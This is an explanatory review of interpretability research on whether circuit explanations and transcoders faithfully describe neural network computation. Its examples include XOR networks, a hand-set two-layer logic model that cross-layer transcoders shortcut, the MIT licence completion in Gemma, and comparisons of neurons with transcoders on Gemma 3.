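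Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for where it fits in the network. XOR can be described as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test a candidate algorithm, a researcher can assign each of its intermediate steps to some neurons, replace those neurons' values with values from another input, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The team tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons.

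As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one interpretation of exactly one circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

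These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different explanations, and XOR has only four input combinations, too few to rule out many explanations. But extra connections don't account for two different algorithms passing the same intervention test. Méloux and colleagues also report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

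Several explanations of the same behavior can all be true. In the OR gate from the indirect-object section, {A} and {B} are both sufficient circuits, and both components do perform the task. The paper mentions a similar case in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics make the same predictions from different starting points.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour and allow people to control it, so it doesn't matter if several explanations do. The datapoint feature fails even by this standard, because it gives the wrong prediction as soon as somebody changes one input. Researchers who want a single answer could use stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify each part it leaves out, but it's unknown whether that would be enough. The problem may also be confined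 to toy networks, though Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who believes this should explain why it would disappear in larger ones.

Another possibility is that the competing circuits differ only superficially. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study by Bayat Makou and others in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. The paper treats non-unique explanations as acceptable and examines what follows when someone relies on one of them. Its own circuits, when tested, were not functionally interchangeable.

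### Does matching every layer rule this out?

Olah's argument that transcoders can't stray far from the original relies on their having to match it after every layer. The XOR circuits only had to get the final answer right. Requiring them to also reproduce the network's intermediate values would probably eliminate many of the 85, but it wouldn't help choose among the 159 algorithm placements, which all describe the same intact network.

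The absolute-value transcoder meets the condition on $p$ but still has the wrong mechanism. It has one layer and one nonlinearity, and it reproduces the output. Layer-by-layer matching therefore limits how much a per-layer transcoder can rearrange the steps between layers, but not how it computes the output within a layer.

The sorting analogy makes the constraint look tighter than it is, because it requires a match on every list, while a transcoder only has to match on its training data. A program could match on one common list by storing the right memory states for it, without sorting anything. An MLP layer also does far more than one operation between comparisons, since thousands of neurons act in parallel.

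Ameisen and colleagues hope that a broad training set and layer-by-layer matching keep the problem small. Olah's toy example had plenty of random inputs besides $p$, and they didn't prevent memorisation. But $p$ made up 5% of the data, and it seems unlikely that a single activation vector makes up that much of a language model's data, although boilerplate text does recur. If memorisation depends on the product of repetition and sparsity pressure, a stronger sparsity penalty could compensate for rarer repeats.

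*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders on a model with known components. The transcoder's output directions were closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. But a cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the directions were still well off even though the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01. The paper argues that a transcoder can't learn convenient but unfaithful features because it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour across the input distribution. "Can't" is too strong, since Olah's transcoder did learn such features.

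Bushnaq and colleagues describe a check that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. Researchers can score a replacement in three ways: with every layer reading the original model's activations, with every layer reading activations that contain earlier errors, or with only one layer replaced at a time. If each replacement layer did exactly what the original MLP does, the three scores would be similar. The datapoint feature would score well as long as it received $p$ exactly. If an earlier layer's error lowered the first input to 0.9, the second and third outputs would each be wrong by 0.1, and the scores would start to diverge. But similar scores wouldn't prove that the mechanisms match, because the test inputs might never move the activations in a direction that exposes the difference.

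## The two-step logic example: a cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

The absolute-value example showed how a transcoder can misrepresent the computation within a single layer. A CLT can also misrepresent computation across layers, because an early feature can supply a result that the original model computes in a later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Georg Lange and colleagues, shows this in a model small enough to write out in full.

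### Two layers with hand-set weights

The model has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. There is no attention, only two MLP layers with residual connections. The researchers set the weights by hand, so the correct circuit isn't in doubt. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

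If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the two results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

| Input (a, b, c, d) | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
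| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are 16 possible inputs, and the answer is true for four of them. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

### A lookup table in the first layer

The researchers trained a CLT and a pair of PLTs on all 16 inputs, with 32 features per layer. The CLT and the PLTs both reconstructed the two MLP outputs perfectly.

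The PLT for the second layer recovered the real second step. Its encoder reads only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and it fires only on the four true inputs. The architecture didn't force this result, because the residual stream still carries $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ after the first layer, and the PLT could have computed the answer from them.

The CLT used eight of its 32 first-layer features and none of its second-layer features. Four of the eight each correspond to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true. On that input, the corresponding feature alone writes the intermediate results to the first layer's output and the final answer to the second layer's output. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false, and they cancel wrong contributions. Together, the eight features work as a lookup table. In an attribution graph, the inputs would lead to the answer in one step, and nothing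 would lead from the intermediate results to the answer.

A single feature couldn't have covered all four true inputs. In their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues describe a "parallelogram constraint" on what one feature can compute. A feature's preactivation $p$ is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so

$$p(1,-1) + p(-1,1) = p(1,1) + p(-1,-1).$$

If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that fires in both cases where $a$ and $b$ differ must therefore also fire in at least one case where they are equal. The same constraint prevents a feature from detecting in one step that two digits add up to 5. Such a feature would have to fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so it would also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

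A shortcut of this kind therefore needs a separate feature for each case. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the hand-set design would need 21 neurons, but the shortcut would need $2^{10}$, or 1,024, features, one for each true combination. A CLT with millions of features has room for that many. With 30 pairs, the shortcut would need over a billion features and would no longer fit. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for larger problems, which could force a CLT to learn the real steps. But a larger dictionary also has room for more shortcuts. That might be one reason larger CLTs responded to perturbations slightly less faithfully than smaller ones, though nobody has shown the connection.

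### Changing an intermediate result

The researchers broke the connection between the original model's two layers and the model stopped working, which confirmed that it needs its second step. They don't report making the same change in the transcoders, but the weights determine most of what would happen.

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$ and $g$ are both 1 and the output is 1. Setting $e$ to 0 in the residual stream between the layers makes the original model compute $\text{ReLU}(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 - 1)$, which is 0.

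The PLT also gives 0. Its second layer reads only $e$ to $h$, which now have the same values as on the unaltered input (1, 1, 1, −1), and the PLT gets that input right. The CLT's first-layer features have already read $a$ to $d$ and written a 1 to the final output, so changing $e$ doesn't affect them.

| Input and change | Original | PLT | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1), no change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
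| (1, −1, 1, −1), e set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1), no change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1), e set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The CLT column assumes that the CLT's second-layer features stay inactive. They never fire on the 16 training inputs, but one might fire on the altered state, which combines values that never occur together in training. That feature would then have to write exactly the right correction, which it was never trained to do.

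Even a perturbation test could make this failure look mild. Setting $e$ to 0 changes the original model's residual stream by −1 in each of the directions $e$ and $i$. The CLT's residual stream changes only in the direction of $e$, where the researcher made the change. The cosine similarity between the two changes is 0.71 and the normalised error is 0.5, although the CLT didn't respond at all. The error is 1 when measured on the second MLP's output alone.

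The other metrics don't detect the missing step. The reconstruction error is zero, and the outputs match on every input even when the replacement model runs end to end. The researchers don't report graph scores, but zero error means the replacement and completeness scores must both be 1, as with the memorised point in the absolute-value example. The PLT would get the same scores. The CLT's graph would also have shorter paths, which normally counts as an advantage.

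### Why extra decoders are cheap

The CLT skips the second step only when the sparsity penalty is strong enough and there are enough features. Skipping it reduces the number of active features. To simplify the count, suppose that a false value is 0, so that no feature has to be active to represent it. (The researchers standardised the activations before training, so their counts differ.) If the original neurons served as features, an average of 1.25 would be active per input, one in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. A lookup table with a separate feature for each of the 12 inputs that have at least one true XOR lowers the first layer's average to 12/16, or 0.75. With PLTs, the second layer still needs a feature for the four inputs that make its output true, so the total is 1.0. A CLT can instead give the first-layer features for those four inputs a second decoder vector, which keeps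 the total at 0.75.

The extra decoder vectors cost little because the penalty uses the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the length of the joined vector is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = 2.$$

Four separate features with one such decoder each have a total length of 4. In general, the total length of $N$ equally long decoders is $\sqrt{N}$ times the length of one decoder if they belong to one feature, and $N$ times if they belong to $N$ features.

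The tanh in the penalty makes the difference larger. If the activation is 1 and the constant $c$ is 1, the penalty for the feature with four decoders is $\tanh(2)$, or 0.96, times the penalty coefficient. For four separate features, it is $4\tanh(1)$, or 3.05, times the coefficient. TopK methods fix the number of active features, so they don't penalize additional decoders.

A shallow network can often imitate a deep one if it has enough units, and a CLT's first layer is a very wide shallow network with connections to every later output. The sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many exist, so needing a large number of features does not in itself discourage shortcuts. The first layer also needs some active features to reconstruct its own MLP, and those features can write to later layers with little added penalty.

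### Where the active features are in real models

If CLTs move work into early layers, their early layers should have more active features (a higher L0) than those of PLTs. The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small. They trained both types on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer. They trained the PLTs for all layers together, as with the CLT, to rule out the training method as the cause of any difference. The L0 of the CLT's first layer was often more than three times that of its later layers, while the PLTs had a similar L0 throughout.

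They also built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B and measured how much of the positive contribution to the top logit came from features in each layer. If $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$ and $w_k$ is the weight of edge $k$, the share from layers 0 to $n$ is

$$S(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{n}\sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k},$$

where the outer sum in the denominator covers all layers. With PLTs, the share grew roughly in a straight line with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised passages, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. The write-up gives their number as 60 in the text and 45 in a figure caption, without explaining the difference.

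The GPT-2 comparison is better controlled than the Gemma one, which used transcoders that other teams had trained separately, so the two types may differ in more than which layers their features write to. The measure also favours early layers for CLTs because, as Ameisen and colleagues explain, an edge from a CLT feature combines the feature's effects through all the layers it writes to. If a layer-1 feature acts mainly through what it writes at layer 20, its whole contribution counts towards layer 1.

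Neither result shows that the CLTs skipped a step. If the original model detects a concept in its first layer and repeats it in every later layer, a CLT should represent it with a single early feature. That would also raise the first layer's L0 and its share of the attribution.

In the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base, *Cross-Layer TopK* lets the layers compete for a budget of 360 active features per token, an average of ten per layer. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16. Across layers 5 to 27, the allocation closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct when every layer had the same budget (a correlation of 0.85). Most of the budget therefore went to layers that were hard to reconstruct, and the features did not pile up in the first layer.

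The two ends of the model fit the shortcut theory better. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although it was easy to reconstruct. The last layer received only 0.90, and the last few layers generally received few, even though their reconstruction errors had been around 25% with an equal budget. The paper explains both results by saying that early features can write to later layers with little penalty, citing Lange and colleagues.

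This CLT's ranking rule strongly favours early features because it multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its joined decoder vectors. If all decoders have length 1, a first-layer feature that writes to all 36 layers scores six times as high as an equally active last-layer feature. The JumpReLU version in the same comparison penalised only the number of active features, so extra decoders added no penalty. Its allocation varied more, from 1.35 to 28.49 features per layer, but it also peaked in layer 16. Leaving extra decoders unpenalised therefore doesn't always concentrate features in the first layer. Depth, dictionary size or the training data might explain why GPT-2 looked different, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

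### How Gemma completes the MIT licence

The most specific evidence from a real model concerns a memorised text, the MIT software licence. Its list of permissions includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", followed by "sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with a probability of almost 100%. The question is whether the model only recalls the passage or also uses its general knowledge of English.

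In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the answer. One group promotes any form of the word, such as "sell", "sold" or "sale". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The first group receives input from features for "and/or" and for software licences. It also receives input directly from words in the licence, which may reflect a memorised association. If so, the model's general language circuits remain active and memorisation adds a correction.

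The CLT graph also has features that promote forms of "sell" and one that fires on every comma in the list, but these connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify individual tokens or fire on almost everything. On this reading, the model looks up a memorised passage. The researchers found nothing in the CLT graph that corresponds to the present-tense features.

To test whether the present-tense features do anything outside the licence, the researchers then had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features fired in the expected place on 11 of the verb-list prompts and on none of the controls. Steering two of the features by a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The steering had a similar effect on a made-up licence, where the model switched to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

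The present-tense features also work on texts other than the MIT licence, so the researchers argue that a CLT hides a step the model performs when it merges them into a feature for the licence. Merging them would be reasonable if they fired only on the licence. The steering result supports the researchers' argument by showing that the direction the PLT found affects the verb form on the licence itself.

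This still doesn't establish that the PLT graph is right. The features missed nine of the 20 lists, so "lists of present-tense verbs" is at best a rough label. The CLT may lack a matching feature because its dictionary is too small or was trained differently, not because the sparsity penalty removed it. The researchers say the CLT could be correct here, in which case Gemma uses a shallow lookup and the PLT adds steps that don't exist. A PLT can also learn a wrong mechanism within one layer, as the absolute-value example showed. Disagreement between the two graphs shows only that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete.

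This kind of mismatch made the team suspicious of CLTs. Results that looked solid with PLTs often failed to appear with CLTs, and steering with CLT features was harder than expected. In the perturbation tests on the 18-layer model, however, CLTs and PLTs matched the original model's responses about equally well. Skipped steps may be common on some prompts without dominating the average.

### Merging a repeated feature or skipping a step

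CLTs are meant to merge repeated features, such as the long chain of Copenhagen features in the PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". One practical reason to merge such a chain, according to Ameisen and colleagues, is that it breaks if the transcoder for one layer lacks its Copenhagen feature, and the researcher then can't trace the path any further back.

The same prompt shows the risk of merging, because the CLT graph also leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Copenhagen features activating other Copenhagen features is repetition, but when Copenhagen features activate Denmark features that then strengthen Copenhagen, two different concepts interact, and merging hides that interaction. The PLT graph alone can't establish whether the original model has this interaction too.

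Lange and colleagues suggest two ways to distinguish the cases. The first is to check whether the early layer writes in a different direction from the later one. In the logic model, $e$ and $i$ have separate directions, so $e$ can't be an early copy of $i$. The second is to block the later layer from reading what the earlier layer wrote, while leaving the rest of the stream intact. If the layers are only adding to the same feature, each can still contribute, and the behaviour should persist. If the later layer depends on the earlier result, the behaviour should fail. Blocking one connection without disturbing others is easy in the logic model but much harder in a language model, where features share directions.

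### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

One reader of the work wanted to see the logic model and the CLT give different outputs on some new input, since in their view unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar data. They suggested using numbers other than 1 and −1. The researchers haven't published such a test, and the result would depend on the trained weights, but an invented shortcut shows what could happen. Suppose the final answer comes from four first-layer features, one for each true case:

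$$\text{ReLU}(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3).$$

Their sum is correct on all 16 original inputs. On (0.9, −0.9, 0.9, −0.9), the original model computes $e = g = 0.8$ and $i = 0.6$, and the shortcut also gives 0.6. On (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), the original model computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, but the shortcut gives 0. A wrong mechanism can therefore pass on one new input and fail on another, so the result of a test on new data depends on which inputs are chosen.

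Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on other data, and thought this might also be worth testing on real language models. He linked it to a result the team couldn't explain, that CLTs fail on memorised sequences even though these should be the simplest. But he considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than matching behaviour, because two programs can multiply any pair of numbers perfectly by different methods, like the two sorting algorithms in Olah's note. The reader answered that this kind of difference didn't concern them.

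The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because an intervention is also a kind of new input. If someone changes an intermediate result, the two multiplication programs will usually give different answers. Likewise, the CLT in the logic example is right on all 16 inputs but wrong when someone changes $e$. That failure doesn't matter for predicting a model's answers to ordinary text, but it does matter to anyone who uses the graph to decide which component to change or wants to know whether the model worked out an answer or recalled it.

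A second reader asked whether the missing step matters, given that a single layer could do the whole task. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps, and that a CLT is meant to show people how the original model solved the task. He accepted that one layer can reconstruct the outputs perfectly "always and everywhere". That is true for the 16 inputs, but for arbitrary real numbers a finite layer of ReLU features can only approximate this two-step function.

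### Proposed fixes

Lange and colleagues propose several changes to training but had not systematically tested any of them at the time of writing. The change they consider most promising in the near term is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that four decoders of length 1 count as 4 instead of 2.

A reader who had tried something similar while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how L0 varied across layers. The lengths of the decoder vectors varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. This was an informal experiment, but the formula may explain why the effect might be small. With an activation and constant of 1, the change raises the penalty for a feature with four decoders only from $\tanh(2)$ to $\tanh(4)$, or from 0.96 to just under 1.00, because the tanh has already levelled off. Applying the tanh to each decoder separately and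 summing would give 3.05, the same as for four features with one decoder each. That should remove the advantage of cross-layer features, but it would also penalise those that correctly represent something repeated across many layers.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, for example the next five. In an 80-layer model, this would reduce the number of layer-to-layer decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would also take much less compute. It would prevent long jumps but not short ones. In the logic example, the skipped step is in the next layer, so the CLT could still skip it.

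The researchers also consider penalising large differences in L0 between layers, but this might force a CLT to learn spurious features for layers that do little. *Cross-Layer TopK* tries a version of this idea for a different purpose, with a Per-Layer TopK baseline that gives every layer ten active features. Reconstruction was only slightly worse. But having the same number of active features in each layer doesn't guarantee that the CLT reproduces the correct steps, since an early feature could still supply the result while middle-layer features are active. Nobody tested whether the evenly spread CLT was more faithful.

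A more direct approach would reward features whose activations follow those of the model's own neurons. That should work in the logic example, where each neuron has one meaning, but most neurons in a language model are polysemantic.

Olah's Jacobian penalty is another candidate. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the original second layer's output changes by 1 for each unit of change in $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. The CLT has no active features that read the second layer's input, so all four of its derivatives are 0, and the squared distance between the Jacobians is 4. The penalty would therefore detect the skipped step on an ordinary training input, even if nobody knew that $e$ exists.

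## Pruned neurons against transcoders on Gemma 3: when the metrics disagree

In the logic example, the correct circuit can be read directly from the weights. Real language models have no known correct circuit to compare against, so researchers judge a replacement by its scores, and different metrics can favour different replacements. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a replacement model built from the MLP's own neurons, and each method scored better on some metrics. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google.

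### A replacement model made of neurons

Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the input $x$:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_{\text{gate}}^{i}\cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_{\text{up}}^{i}\cdot x.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron's output is $a_i$ times its output direction $d_i$. When $g_i$ is large, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, and the neuron is most sensitive to the direction $u_i w_{\text{gate}}^{i} + g_i w_{\text{up}}^{i}$. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are both 2, that direction is $w_{\text{up}}^{i} + w_{\text{gate}}^{i}$. If $g_i$ is 2 and $u_i$ is −2, it is $w_{\text{up}}^{i} - w_{\text{gate}}^{i}$. Strong activations of both signs are about equally common, so one gated neuron behaves like two features with different input directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski count these two features separately, which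 gives 20,480 units for the 10,240 neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B.

At each layer and token, the researchers keep the most active units, usually 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. Without further changes, transcoders do better than pruned neurons on both FVU and KL divergence. They suspect that Gemma 3's extra normalisation step after each MLP pushes the neurons' FVU above 1.

They therefore trained a linear correction of the pruned output $y$:

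$$\hat{y} = W y + b.$$

Since $y$ is a sum of terms $a_i d_i$, $W$ in effect changes each neuron's output direction from $d_i$ to $W d_i$. The neurons still activate on the same inputs. Training minimised both the FVU of each layer and the KL divergence between the original and corrected models.

One larger correction adds a skip connection, a linear map from the layer's input to its output, and another gives each active neuron an additional output vector. A skip connection can improve reconstruction, but its contribution bypasses the neurons, so an explanation in terms of neurons leaves it out.

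### The results, metric by metric

The comparison includes Gemma Scope transcoders, which Google DeepMind released, and TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active.

| Metric | Which replacement does better |
|---|---|
| FVU | Transcoders, compared with neurons that have the basic correction |
| KL divergence | Corrected neurons |
| Replacement score at 10–100 active units per token | Gemma Scope beats pruned neurons; TopK transcoders don't |
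| Jacobian agreement in late layers | Pruned neurons, even uncorrected |
| Detecting word pairs | Transcoders |

The FVU result depends on which correction the neurons receive. In an appendix covering several models, transcoders score better than neurons with the basic correction but worse than neurons whose correction includes a skip connection, so the skip connection seems to be enough to put neurons ahead. Adding the skip connection made little difference to KL divergence.

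To measure the replacement score, Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs for 30 short passages. In a neuron graph, an error node holds the contributions of the neurons that pruning removed, so an unpruned MLP always scores 1.0. When L0 is low enough for people to read the graph, Gemma Scope features account for more of the influence than the same number of neurons.

Model size also affects this score. With the sparser Gemma Scope transcoders, the median fell from 0.62 on the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B to 0.49 on the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, although L0 was between 41 and 47 for both models at the one layer where the researchers report it. The deeper model's longer paths probably explain part of the drop.

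The metrics also disagree about transcoders alone. The table shows results for Gemma 3 4B, with the FVU and Jacobian figures taken at layer 22. The KL values are very high for a single MLP, so they probably come from replacing every layer, but the paper doesn't specify this.

| Transcoder | L0 | FVU | KL | Jacobian cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 | 0.276 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
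| TopK, encoders started at neuron directions | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| TopK, each feature active only when its neuron is | 32 | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| TopK, features pulled towards combinations of four neurons | 32 | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |
| Gemma Scope, sparser | 47 | 0.156 | 4.59 | 0.202 |
| Gemma Scope, denser | 154 | 0.106 | 1.23 | 0.296 |

The sparser Gemma Scope transcoder has a slightly lower FVU than the TopK transcoder with 64 active features, but its KL divergence is six times as high. The FVUs aren't strictly comparable, since Gemma Scope reconstructs the MLP output after normalisation. Still, Gemma Scope had the better replacement scores, even though this version has the worst KL divergence in the table. This can happen because a graph, unlike an end-to-end run, never exposes a transcoder to errors from earlier layers.

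### Training on output agreement

The linear correction for the neurons was trained partly on KL divergence, but the transcoders weren't. A fairer test would add the same kind of correction to the transcoders and train it in the same way, but the paper doesn't include one. The neurons did better on KL across several models, but the difference in training was present in those models too and could explain the result.

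Results with sparse autoencoders suggest this could matter a good deal. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) started with autoencoders trained only to reconstruct activations, then trained them for another 25 million tokens on a mix of reconstruction error and KL divergence. Inserting an autoencoder into a language model makes its next-token predictions worse, and the extra training removed 20–50% of that damage. Small adapters placed after the autoencoder gave about 60% of the same improvement, and combining methods added little. Karvonen concludes that reconstruction training leaves an error that several simple methods can fix. Transcoders may have a similar error, which the neuron comparison corrected for only one of the two methods it compared.

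Bushnaq and colleagues ran a comparison with matched training objectives on their four-layer language model. Their weight-based method at first had a better trade-off between sparsity and output loss than PLTs or CLTs, but it had trained on the model's outputs while the transcoders had trained on activations. With matched objectives, its lead disappeared. This result doesn't show that the neurons' lead would disappear too, because it involves a different method and a much smaller model, but it does show how much the training objective can affect such a comparison.

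The output-trained transcoders had better output agreement, but they were less robust to changes in the evaluation and their features were less coherent. To measure coherence, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model did about equally well with the weight components and ordinary transcoders, and worse with the output-trained transcoders.

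In Karvonen's experiments, training on KL alone tended to worsen reconstruction, because a model can reach the same output through different activations. In ReLU autoencoders, the mixed objective made single features better at detecting chosen concepts, but it made removing features less effective at correcting a classifier's bias.

None of the transcoders in the table above were trained on KL, so comparing them avoids that difference in training. Starting the encoders at neuron directions raised FVU from 0.195 to 0.209 but lowered KL from 1.29 to 1.16, and tying each feature to one neuron had a similar effect. Pulling features towards combinations of neurons raised both FVU and KL. Staying close to neurons may therefore improve outputs slightly but worsen reconstruction, though the differences are small and the table gives no error margins. This evidence is much weaker than what the comparison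 between corrected neurons and transcoders seems to provide.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features resemble neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder closely matches a neuron's input direction and its decoder closely matches the same neuron's output direction. They require a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. These thresholds are far above chance, because in 2,560 dimensions even the closest of 20,000 random directions would usually have a similarity below 0.1.

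At the 0.7 threshold, neuron features make up 14–59% of active features in the later half of the model across 13 open transcoders, with a median of 51%. At the looser threshold, the share is 58–83% for the Gemma 3 transcoders, measured at a single layer two thirds of the way through the model. Neuron features are a much smaller part of the dictionary, 4–31% in the later layers, but they fire far more often than other features.

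On Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires on about a third as many tokens as its neuron does, mostly tokens where the neuron is strongly active. If the model computes with individual neurons, such a feature is a faithful description, but a researcher could have used the neuron instead.

In two open CLTs, the more a feature writes to later layers, the less its encoder resembles any neuron's input direction (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93). Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a CLT feature that correctly merges a concept repeated over several layers might not match any single neuron either.

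### Whose Jacobian matches the MLP's?

Neuron features account for almost all of the agreement between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP. Its neuron features alone also reach about 0.3, while its other features reach only about 0.05. Pruned neurons without correction beat the Gemma Scope transcoders by 0.1 to 0.2 in late layers.

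A score of 0.3 is low partly because a transcoder with $k$ active features has a Jacobian of rank at most $k$. The researchers therefore calculate the best cosine similarity that any matrix of that rank could have:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}},$$

where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of the MLP's Jacobian, from largest to smallest. The pruned neurons get most of the way to this limit, so rank alone doesn't explain why transcoders do worse.

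The test favours neurons in one respect, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. Pruned neurons keep some of those terms exactly, and a neuron feature is by definition close to one of them. The match between neuron features and the Jacobian is therefore less surprising than it sounds.

But a feature that combines neurons doesn't have to score badly. Suppose two neurons are equally active, with unrelated input and output directions of length 1. A feature that copies one of them has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with their joint Jacobian. A feature that reads the sum of their input directions and writes the sum of their output directions also scores 0.71, because it captures both real connections but adds two that don't exist. The low score of the other features therefore counts against them, unless the neurons they combine are rarely active together.

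Jacobians also describe only very small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test the transcoders' responses to larger interventions in general, so a feature with a poor Jacobian score might still predict what happens when a researcher removes it.

### Features that change with the random seed

The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders on the same data with different random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. The table shows the results for TopK transcoders at layer 22 with 64 active features.

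| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both | Share of recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

Around 90% of neuron features recur at every size. Of the remaining features, about 9% recur in the smallest dictionary and 1% in the largest. Making the dictionary 32 times larger only roughly doubled the number of recurring features, so most of the added features depended on the seed. In a related result, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of features transcoders used in their small model grew roughly in step with dictionary size, while their own method used 6,500 to 7,000 components regardless of how many it was allowed.

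The pattern is very different for JumpReLU transcoders, the type used in Gemma Scope and most other open releases. With a dictionary of 262,000 features, they had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features were not copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in an appendix without explaining it, although it contradicts their general conclusion that the features transcoders learn reliably are mostly neuron features.

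A feature can change with the seed and still be faithful, and part of the variation in the TopK runs may come from incomplete training. The encoders of non-neuron features stayed close to their random starting points, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Suppose two runs learn the same direction, but each final encoder still has a similarity of $c$ with its own random start. If the random parts are unrelated, the two encoders have a similarity of $1 - c^2$, which falls below the 0.7 threshold once $c$ exceeds 0.55. The similarities to the starting points were spread almost evenly over the whole range, so roughly four in ten of these features could fall below the threshold even if both runs had learned the same thing.

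Reconstruction training can also miss the right units even when an exact copy is possible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second MLP, with the same design and number of neurons, to imitate the layer 17 MLP. Its FVU was only 0.023, but just 72.6% of the original's neurons had a match in it.

Even with complete training, two runs could find different valid descriptions. One might divide a neuron's activity by topic and the other by grammar, and both could predict the MLP's response correctly. Méloux and colleagues found many valid explanations for the same weights in XOR networks. But instability between runs does mean that we can't treat one run's dictionary as the list of units the model itself uses.

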